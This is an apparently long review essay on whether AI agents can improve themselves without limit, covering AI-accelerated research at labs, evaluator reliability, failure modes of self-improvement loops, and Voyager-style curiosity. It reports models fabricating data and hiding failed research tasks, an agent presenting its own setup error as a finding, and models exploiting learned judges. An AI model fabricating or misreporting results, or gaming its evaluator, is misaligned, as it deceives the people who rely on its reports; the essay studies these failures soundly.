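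The author concedes that notes supply information, while "the real intelligence gains only happen in the next generation of AI models", but replies that people are in a similar position, since adults keep acquiring knowledge without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems. This comparison partly answers Byrnes, whose own example of unlimited development is a species whose brain design hardly changed. But learning a new idea from reading changes a person's brain, and the comparison doesn't show whether a frozen model can get as much from a page of notes.

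The author suggests that if the gap between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the whole process would be functionally identical to continual learning. A commenter described a slow version that already exists. Documentation that someone publishes online will probably end up in the training data of later models, which will then know some of it without looking it up. But the argument relies on better models continuing to arrive "by the usual process", in which a company's researchers train them. An agent with good notes may therefore stop improving in important ways unless somebody replaces its model. The case for unlimited development then depends on whether agents can also take over the work of training new models.

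### Models that help build their successors

At AI companies, language-model agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, and this work partly determines the next model's weights. The weights therefore change from one model to the next, even though no single agent rewrites its own, so the objection that the weights are frozen doesn't apply to the cycle as a whole.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a more controlled test, each new model tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025,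 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

It is hard to tell from these figures who is in charge of the work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude led rather than just helped with. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the share depends on what those models classify as leading, and the increase is probably more informative than the level.

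OpenAI studied the narrower question of whether agents finish the work researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

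Researchers could be writing more code and running more experiments without producing better models any sooner. The most direct evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

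The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, or because its earlier scores were too low.

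METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

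METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This outside assessment of how much the models help went further than Anthropic's own.

### From faster research to unlimited improvement

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks a doubling in the pace of progress implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and improvements in algorithms that make better use of that power. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, algorithms would have to contribute three units for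 the total to double from two to four. She settles on a speed-up in algorithmic progress of roughly two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve. She calls her figure very uncertain, and it would change a lot if experiments mattered more or less than she assumes.

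If better models speed up research further and the research produces better models, the process could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could reach that conclusion.

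Anthropic acknowledges that its curves could flatten if chips or electricity run short, or if larger training runs don't produce good research judgement, though it considers this unlikely. The cycle at AI companies is better evidence for accumulation than anything a folder of skills has produced so far, but a year of faster progress can't establish that the accumulation has no limit.

### Do people still choose the direction?

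Critics can reply that it is the companies' researchers who are developing without a fixed limit, using very good tools. If people still choose the problems and decide which results to believe, they do most of the selection, in Byrnes's sense, and the agents mainly do the generation.

The companies largely agree with this description. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) states that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence because a decision that redirects months of work can take one sentence to write down. METR's assessment, as summarized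 by Globaia, is stronger evidence. It found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

Agents have more freedom within a problem that someone else has chosen. In one experiment Anthropic describes, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The measure was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

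Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, then asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. This suggests that the models are improving at small decisions about what to try next. It doesn't show that they have better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher did badly. The test also didn't cover larger decisions, such as which problem deserves a year of work, and these may require a different ability.

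Anthropic answers the critics that choosing research directions may matter less than they think. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who spend their time only on choosing directions can steer far more work than before. That is a strong reason to expect fast progress, but it doesn't make the agents able to develop independently, since people would still be choosing the directions. More boldly, Anthropic suggests that taste is another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. METR's interviews support this a little, since some of Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in the models' attempts at autonomous contributions.

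## The case that agents improve only as far as their evaluator reaches

People still choose research directions at AI companies, partly because nothing can check such a choice quickly. A test suite can show within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take a year to find out that a research question was the wrong one. According to the third position, this difference is the main limit on self-improving agents.

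In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues argue in detail that agents improve only as far as their evaluator reaches. They classify systems partly by who or what confirms that a change is an improvement. Sometimes a person reviews every change. Far more often an automatic signal decides, while people audit the results and control what gets released. In a closed loop, the system produces, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Closed loops are rare in the survey, and what Chen and colleagues call open-ended self-improvement requires one that can also rewrite its own definition of "better".

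### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a system can trust them:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept a result only if it follows from fixed rules. An agent can work against one indefinitely without ever accepting a false proof.
- Execution feedback comes from running something, such as a program's tests. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a case that the tests leave out.
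- Learned judges are models that score other work. They can't reliably judge what they don't understand, and a system that trains against one may learn to exploit its weaknesses.
- Intrinsic signals come from the model whose work is in question, such as its confidence or how often it repeats the same answer. They are the cheapest to collect and the easiest to game.

Evaluators lower on this list are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker gave AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 the strongest kind of support, but it can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. A learned judge can evaluate almost anything. In the study that made such judges popular, they agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

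According to the survey, the systems that have improved most tend to have the strongest evaluators. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that generate programs and score them automatically, have found new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's AI infrastructure. Results are much weaker when a model only rereads its own work. In a study of literary translation covering nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and less consistently made the translation more faithful to the original.

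Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and evaluators may not fully explain it. Experiments are quick and easy to publish when results take little effort to check, so researchers have put more work into programming and mathematics. That extra work would have produced more successes in those fields even if the quality of the evaluator made little difference.

The Mirror Loop experiment is more direct, because it adds a check to a loop that otherwise has none. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, on four kinds of task, with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. Adding a single verification step in the third round was enough to make the answers start changing again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed,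 not how much they improved, but a loop that only rewords its answers won't improve them much.

### Four ways a loop goes wrong

In a self-confirming loop, the same model produces the work and judges it, so it tends to miss its own errors. Suppose developers reward a model for answers it is confident in. Training then reinforces those answers whether they are right or wrong. The model becomes more confident in its mistakes, which receive even more reward in the next round. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, found that rewards of this kind are systematically too high for confident mistakes.

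Something similar can happen without any training. If an agent with frozen weights writes a skill and then decides whether to keep it, the same blind spots affect both steps. Agents can also misreport their own results. SciIntegrity-Bench put seven leading models in situations where the only honest response was to admit that a research task had failed. They failed to do so in 34.2% of cases. When the data for a task was missing, all seven models made up data, though some disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to finish sharply reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models still fabricated data. An agent's own report that a method worked is therefore a poor reason to save the method.

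Model collapse happens when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1% of the sentences a model writes contain a rare word, and the next model learns only from 100 of the first model's sentences, chosen at random. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 contains the word, in which case the next model can't learn the word or pass it on. Over many generations, other rare cases disappear the same way, and the output narrows towards what is most typical. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed this loss of rare cases in models trained repeatedly on their own output, and the models eventually degenerated.

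Zenil (2026) argues mathematically that such decay follows whenever the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. The usual reply is that developers can keep that share from shrinking by mixing in real data and filtering what the model generates. Chen and colleagues find both sides persuasive. Loops with no outside input degrade, but no practical system has to run that way, and nobody has established how little outside input is enough. Agents with frozen weights avoid the strict form of this problem. It matters more when each generation of models helps to train the next, and it supports part of Byrnes's worry that later generations would get dumber.

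A loop can also lose variety even when every individual judgement in it is correct. In some training methods, one copy of a model writes problems for another to solve, and is rewarded when they are the right difficulty. The first copy finds a narrow type of problem that reliably earns the reward and keeps producing it, so the second practises little else. Long conversations between models similarly tend to end up in the same few states, whatever topic they started with. This is a particular danger for agents that choose their own curriculum, because a test that marks each answer can't show that the questions have become too similar.

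The remaining failure poses the biggest problem for the third position, because it occurs even when the reward is correct. Lin (2026) used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train models to write code. The reward depended on whether the code passed a correctness check, so there was no learned judge to fool. Over a series of training campaigns, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two common safeguards failed to prevent this: penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and protecting the weights that earlier tasks relied on.

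A good evaluator is therefore not enough to keep a system improving, though other training algorithms may be more stable than this one. It still helps, because developers with a reliable test can see the score fall, stop training, and go back to the best version. In a self-confirming loop, the score may keep rising while the system gets worse.

### Ten rounds with an unreliable evaluator

An example with invented numbers shows how an evaluator that is right most of the time can still limit an agent. The agent proposes 100 changes to itself in each of ten rounds. In the first round, 50 would help and 50 would do harm. Easy improvements run out, so the number of helpful proposals falls by 5 each round, reaching 5 in the tenth. The evaluator accepts every helpful change, but it also accepts one in five of the harmful ones. Each accepted change raises or lowers the agent's real ability by one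 point.

| Round | Helpful changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Total accepted so far | Real gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 216 | 124 |
| 7 | 20 | 16 | 336 | 154 |
| 10 | 5 | 19 | 420 | 130 |

Judged by the evaluator, the agent has made 420 improvements. Its real ability peaks in round seven and then declines, because from round eight it accepts more harmful changes than helpful ones. The evaluator is as accurate as before and still lets through a fifth of the harmful proposals, but there are now far more of them. If the evaluator let through only one in twenty, the agent would finish about 239 points ahead, and if it let through none, the agent would finish 275 points ahead.

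A real agent might do better than this by finding and removing bad changes. It might also do worse, because one accepted error can lead to others, as wrong skills did in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. Research on learned judges has found a similar rise and fall for a different reason. When developers optimise a model hard enough against a judge's score, the true quality of its work peaks and then drops, because the model gets better at exploiting the judge's flaws.

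### Learning how to learn

If a fixed procedure stops working, an agent might do better by changing it. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that lasting improvement across many fields depends on this. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. Their example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She works out that she has good endurance but poor agility, finds out which skills the sport requires, and plans her training accordingly. As she practises, she watches her results and notices when she has stopped improving on her own and needs a coach.

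They divide this ability into three parts: knowing one's own abilities and the available ways of learning, planning what to learn and how, and judging whether the plan is working. For most self-improving agents, people do much of this in advance by choosing the tasks, learning method and measure of success. The agent then follows the same routine however much it or its situation changes.

Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed learning routine to work less well when the agent moves to a new kind of task. For example, training a model on its own successful reasoning can work well in mathematics but may do little for fine motor skills. They also expect the routine to become less effective as the agent improves, because its ability to produce answers can outgrow its ability to check them. This suggests a limit to Pope's account of how a learner can teach itself. Once the learner can produce work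 as good as the best it can recognise, it needs a better evaluator to keep improving.

One of their examples is STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own attempts that reached the right answer. People designed the whole process, and the model controls none of it. Voyager controls more of its own learning because it keeps track of its abilities and chooses its next task. But it always acquires skills the same way and doesn't evaluate whether another way would work better.

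Liu and van der Schaar think agents make more sustained progress when they control more of their own learning. They base this on three case studies that also differ in many other ways, and they call for systematic tests. They don't recommend giving an agent complete control, since it could get stuck in an unproductive routine or drift away from human values. In one arrangement they suggest, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them.

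An agent that changes how it learns still needs an evaluator to tell which method is better. Liu and van der Schaar give a reason why judging a learning method might be easier than judging a single action. The evidence about a single action is often partial or noisy, whereas the agent can judge a learning plan by how its abilities changed over a long period. The longer period helps if luck is distorting the results, but if the agent measures its abilities with a faulty test, it will probably get the same wrong answer however long it waits.

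The best evidence that a system can cope with a faulty test comes from A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues describe as the closest published system to an AI that develops AI by itself. For several weeks, it ran the later stages of training a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement, proposing changes to the data and training recipe, launching runs and deciding what to keep. After four rounds, it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

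Partway through, the system detected that some candidates were setting records on its internal measure without doing better on the external target. It changed its search so that a high internal score counted against a candidate. A system repeating a fixed routine or stuck in a self-confirming loop could not have done this. But the system found the fault by comparing its internal measure with an external one, and people had chosen the objective. It detected a flaw in how it measured progress, which is easier than detecting that the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

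Chen and colleagues call the harder problem frame lock-in. A system can have a reliable evaluator, varied tasks and stable training, and still spend all its effort on a question it should have dropped. Saved experience can make this worse. In one study, records of past failures helped agents work faster on open-ended research tasks, but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach.

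### Judging work that nothing can check

Byrnes's mathematicians could work without a proof checker because they had discernment. If language models had enough of it, they could keep improving where no outside check exists, and the third position would be wrong about their limits. Several recent tests measure how well models judge such work.

SoundnessBench, one of the tests that Chen and colleagues review, uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It compares twelve leading models' judgements of the proposals with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic, and the study concluded that they weren't yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone. Ordinary disagreement among reviewers doesn't explain this optimism. It would stop even an excellent judge from matching their scores exactly,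 but it would push some ratings up and others down.

Models that score finished research can overrate work that reads well. In ResearchArena, coding agents carried out research projects and wrote them up. An automated reviewer that was given only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about the same as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also covered the code and results, and a further review by people, showed that this score was too high. An agent evaluated by such a reviewer might learn to write more convincing papers without doing better research.

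A perfect judge of proposals would still need someone to make them. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish judging a research direction from deciding which questions to consider and from noticing that an old question has stopped mattering. They know of no benchmark for the last two abilities, so the available tests cover only judging directions, the part of discernment that is easier to measure.

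Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has instead tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

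One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how an agent can go wrong without a reliable inner check. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that saved this conclusion would carry an error caused by its own set-up into later projects.

Epoch published a further round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick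 out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The last two habits matter most for an agent that teaches itself. An agent that settles for its first attempt has little to select from. One that prefers its own work may keep a mediocre skill when offered a better one, and will tend to overrate its latest changes to itself. The tests cover a small range of tasks at one organisation, so the exact scores may not carry over to other work. The agents' preference for their own output is harder to dismiss, because earlier research on learned judges found the same bias.

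There is also evidence that models' judgement is improving. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the newer Claude model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while the newer GPT model scored no higher than the older one. Later models also did better than earlier ones in Anthropic's test of decisions about what to try next. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes a newsletter about using AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, with almost no further guidance. On its first attempt, it produced a video with a twist ending. Mollick saw in the video creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert.

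The model had to judge what would impress people without being told, so this is an example of the ability in question. But it is one person's impression of one piece of work, and Mollick himself thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A good first attempt may also need less discernment than recognising and repairing a bad one. Any gain in judgement between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also came with a new model from Anthropic. That is evidence that developers can train better judgement into a model, but an agent that depends on its developers for that hasn't gone beyond its evaluator by itself.

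## Does the agent choose what to learn? Voyager and artificial curiosity

Even if an agent has to rely on its developers for better judgement, it might still choose what to practise. The best-known agent that does this is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in *VOYAGER* (2023). It plays Minecraft, a video game with no storyline or fixed end. Players gather materials and make tools from them, and better tools let them gather harder materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe iron, and an iron pickaxe diamond.

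### How Voyager works

Voyager's main model is GPT-4, whose weights stay frozen, so the agent has to record everything it learns as text or code. Wang and colleagues built three parts around the model: a curriculum that proposes tasks, a loop that writes and corrects programs, and a library that stores the programs that worked.

The curriculum comes from prompting GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt lists what the agent is carrying, the blocks and creatures nearby, its health and hunger, and the tasks it has completed or failed. It also includes background on the game, such as how to obtain diamond ore, in the form of questions and answers generated by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. To keep early proposals simple, Wang and colleagues leave out nearby creatures until the agent has completed five tasks, and health and hunger until it has completed fifteen.

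Once Voyager has a task, GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program to carry it out. The program calls ready-made commands for mining a block, crafting an item or attacking a creature, rather than pressing keys or looking at the screen. Voyager runs the program and collects any error messages from the code and messages from the game about what went wrong. Another copy of GPT-4, the critic, then checks the agent's state to decide whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests what to do, and the first copy rewrites the program. After four failed rounds, Voyager lists the task as too hard for now and requests another.

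When the critic approves a program, Voyager saves it as a skill. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and a third model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To find skills for a new task, Voyager makes an embedding of a rough plan for the task and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a check of 309 retrievals, the top five included the right skill 96.5% of the time.

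Making a furnace shows how the parts work together. Suppose the agent has a pickaxe and a few blocks of cobblestone, and the curriculum proposes "Craft 1 furnace". The model's first program tries to make the furnace immediately and gets back a message that the agent needs more cobblestone. Its second program mines the missing blocks first. The critic finds a furnace in the agent's inventory and approves the program, which Voyager saves as craftFurnace. When the curriculum later proposes smelting five pieces of raw iron, Voyager retrieves craftFurnace, and the model can call it instead of working out again how to make a furnace.

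Wang and colleagues print the code for a smelting skill that does this. It looks for a furnace in the inventory, calls craftFurnace if there isn't one, puts the furnace in an empty space beside the agent and smelts five pieces of iron using coal. The program never checks that the agent has any iron or coal, although the model's instructions require such checks, and the number of pieces is fixed at five. These faults matter when the agent reuses the skill in other circumstances, but the critic would have trouble catching them because it checks only whether the program worked once.

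### What it achieved in 2023

Wang and colleagues found no language-model agent that could play Minecraft, so they adapted three general-purpose ones for comparison. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion also reflects on its mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into smaller ones. The researchers told each agent to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of asking the model for code.

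Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times AutoGPT's average. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs, and ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| Tool | Voyager | Voyager without its skill library | AutoGPT |
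|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run in three) | never | never |

Voyager therefore reached the wooden tool level 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, the stone level 8.5 times as fast and the iron level 6.4 times as fast. ReAct and Reflexion made no tools. These ratios are rough because each agent had only three runs and AutoGPT's times varied greatly between them. Voyager reached the diamond level in only one of its three runs.

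To test whether the skills carried over, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and asked for four things it had not been asked to make before: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, needing 18 to 21 iterations on average. Without its library, it succeeded in eleven but needed 26 to 36 iterations. AutoGPT failed every time by itself and succeeded four times when it could use Voyager's library. The saved skills made the work faster, but GPT-4 and the correction loop completed most of the attempts without them. The test does not show how well the curriculum works, because people chose the tasks.

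Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced six parts of Voyager, one at a time, and counted the items it found:

- With a random curriculum, the count fell by 93%. A fixed list of tasks written by people also did worse than GPT-4's proposals.
- Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later part of the run.
- Without the critic, the count fell by 73%.
- Without messages from the game, the agent found fewer items, though the critic mattered more.
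- Without error messages from the code, it also found fewer items, and again the critic mattered more.
- When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, the agent did far worse. The version with GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items.

The curriculum's importance is the most striking of these results, but the alternatives were weak. The random curriculum drew from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could assign diamond equipment before the agent had a wooden pickaxe. The human-written list had ten steps leading to one diamond, which is a poor plan for finding many different things. The results show that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 chooses better than a person with the same aim would, or better than a simple rule such as making the easiest item the agent doesn't have yet.

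These results and some of the flaws date from 2023. GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and the critic once failed to accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Voyager also couldn't see, so it needed people to describe what was wrong as it built a house and a portal. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a Minecraft agent based on Voyager, addresses this limitation by adding visual information.

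### Whose goals are they?

Nobody told Voyager what to do next during a run, and Wang and colleagues describe its curriculum as driven by curiosity. But they wrote the curriculum's prompt, which includes "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". They also asked for tasks that are "novel and interesting", for rare resources and for better equipment. *VoyagerVision* describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

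The prompt also bans building a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring. It bans placing, building, planting and trading because the critic would have trouble checking them without seeing the screen. The remaining tasks must fit a short template, such as mining, crafting, smelting, killing, cooking or equipping something. Wang and colleagues thus restricted the curriculum to tasks the critic could judge, which limited what the agent could try to learn.

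The game also determines which items exist and what each one requires, and GPT-4 had much of this information before it started. The agent does choose the order in which to get items, and it usefully adapts that order to its surroundings, for example by collecting sand and cactus before iron if it starts in a desert. But if the prompt asked for as much dirt as possible instead, the same agent would presumably collect dirt. It seeks out new things because the prompt tells it to, whereas a curiosity drive is part of the reward that a learner learns from.

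### Two ways to reward curiosity

In reinforcement learning, researchers can make a program curious by rewarding it for surprise. The program keeps a model f that predicts what it will observe next, given its current state s and its action a, and the reward at step t is the size of its mistake:

r(t) = ‖f(s(t), a(t)) − s(t+1)‖²

As the program explores a place, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, which pushes it to go somewhere else. This works well until it encounters something unpredictable, such as the television showing random static in Hughes and colleagues' example. Its prediction errors there never shrink, so the reward stays high and nothing pushes the program to leave.

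Rewarding learning progress avoids this by measuring how fast the learner is changing. Let d(g, τ) be the learner's performance on a goal g after it has trained for a time τ. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes a score of this form, where Δτ is the period over which progress counts:

LP(g, τ) = |d(g, τ) − d(g, τ − Δτ)|

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a goal also scores highly if the learner is getting worse at it. This makes the learner return to skills it is forgetting.

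Suppose a learner has three buttons, each connected to a lamp, and before each press it estimates the probability that the lamp will light. Button A always lights its lamp, and the learner knows this. Button B follows a pattern that the learner has begun to work out. Button C lights its lamp at random, half the time. The best estimate for C is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25 because the outcome is either 0 or 1. The other numbers in this example are invented.

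| Button | Error 100 presses ago | Error now (prediction-error reward) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, learnable | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C, random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A learner rewarded for prediction error keeps choosing C. A learner rewarded for learning progress chooses B until it has worked out the pattern. B's score then falls to zero, and the learner needs something new.

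Suppose someone describes the buttons to a language model and asks which would be most interesting to study. The model would very probably choose B as well, without pressing anything, because its training data includes many texts in which people enjoy puzzles and get bored by coin tosses. If it had no description, it would have to experiment like any other learner. And if B's pattern were far too hard to learn, the model might keep recommending B even after B's learning-progress score dropped to zero.

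Learning progress is hard to measure in practice. Suppose the learner's goal is to light the lamp, and it estimates its success rate from 100 presses at a time. Button C's true rate never changes, but two such estimates will differ by five or six percentage points on average by chance, and the formula counts that difference as progress. Using more presses per estimate would reduce the error, but the learner would spend longer on a useless button. A simpler rule that favours tasks of intermediate difficulty would also fail here, because button C's 50% success rate would look ideal.

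### Combining progress with taste

*OMNI* combines a learning-progress score with a language model to look for tasks that are both learnable and interesting. It uses both because the score doesn't measure whether a task is pointless, and the language model has no information about what a particular learner can currently learn.

Clune and others took this further in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), where a language model also writes the code for new practice environments. The model is shown a few related tasks from an archive and proposes another. The whole archive doesn't fit in its context window, so the system then retrieves the existing tasks most similar to the proposal and uses a model to judge whether the proposal is interestingly new. The paper compares this to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then checks the literature before publishing. The method relies on the assumption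 that recognising a good idea is easier for a model than coming up with one.

Measuring progress takes a lot of practice when there are many possible goals, since a learner has to try each one repeatedly to find out whether it is improving. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own progress, including on goals it has never tried. In a test world called Little-Zoo, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts gave them extensive knowledge about the goals. The agent is closer to curiosity in Byrnes's sense than Voyager is, because it chooses goals based on its own measured learning, although people still defined the set of goals.

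These methods assume that a language model shares people's sense of what is worth learning. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, where five models played a game that 175 people had already played. The player chooses one of six potions, guesses its recipe and finds out whether the guess was right. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and learning some recipes helps with others. After 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions. A player who found one recipe early and kept repeating it would do very well during the game but badly on the test.

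People typically worked through the potions and then rehearsed them in turn. They guessed correctly 40% of the time during the game and 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they tended to choose easy potions and repeat the ones they had solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, and so did Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and practised them in cycles, much as people did. Asking three of the models to reason step by step improved their scores but had little effect on most of their goal choices.

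People learned the other recipes even though, like the models, they hadn't been told about the test. The models that repeated themselves can still be defended, because a player who thinks the aim is to make potions successfully has good reason to stick with a recipe that works. The experiment is a less direct challenge to *OMNI*, which asks a model to judge tasks for another learner. But a model that can describe what makes a task interesting may not choose tasks on that basis when it is the one playing.

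### Exploring somewhere new

An agent also has to find out what there is to learn. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to explore three text-based worlds freely for up to 100 steps. The worlds covered household chores, science experiments and crafting. For each world, the researchers listed checkpoints, such as places, objects and things the agent could do with them, and measured the share the agent discovered.

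Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 49.3%. Three small open models discovered between 22% and 31%, often because they got stuck in loops or stopped early. Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model and had it attempt tasks in those worlds. Opus's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while the small models' notes, which came from patchier exploration, lowered it slightly.

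Training seems to be part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning to complete tasks, its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. An agent rewarded only for finishing gains nothing by opening a cupboard it doesn't need. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly finds that too little exploration limits what agents know about their surroundings more than poor retrieval from memory does. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes a related effect, "exploration collapse", in which an agent settles on one approach as training goes on. Its attempts become so alike that giving it several no longer helps much.

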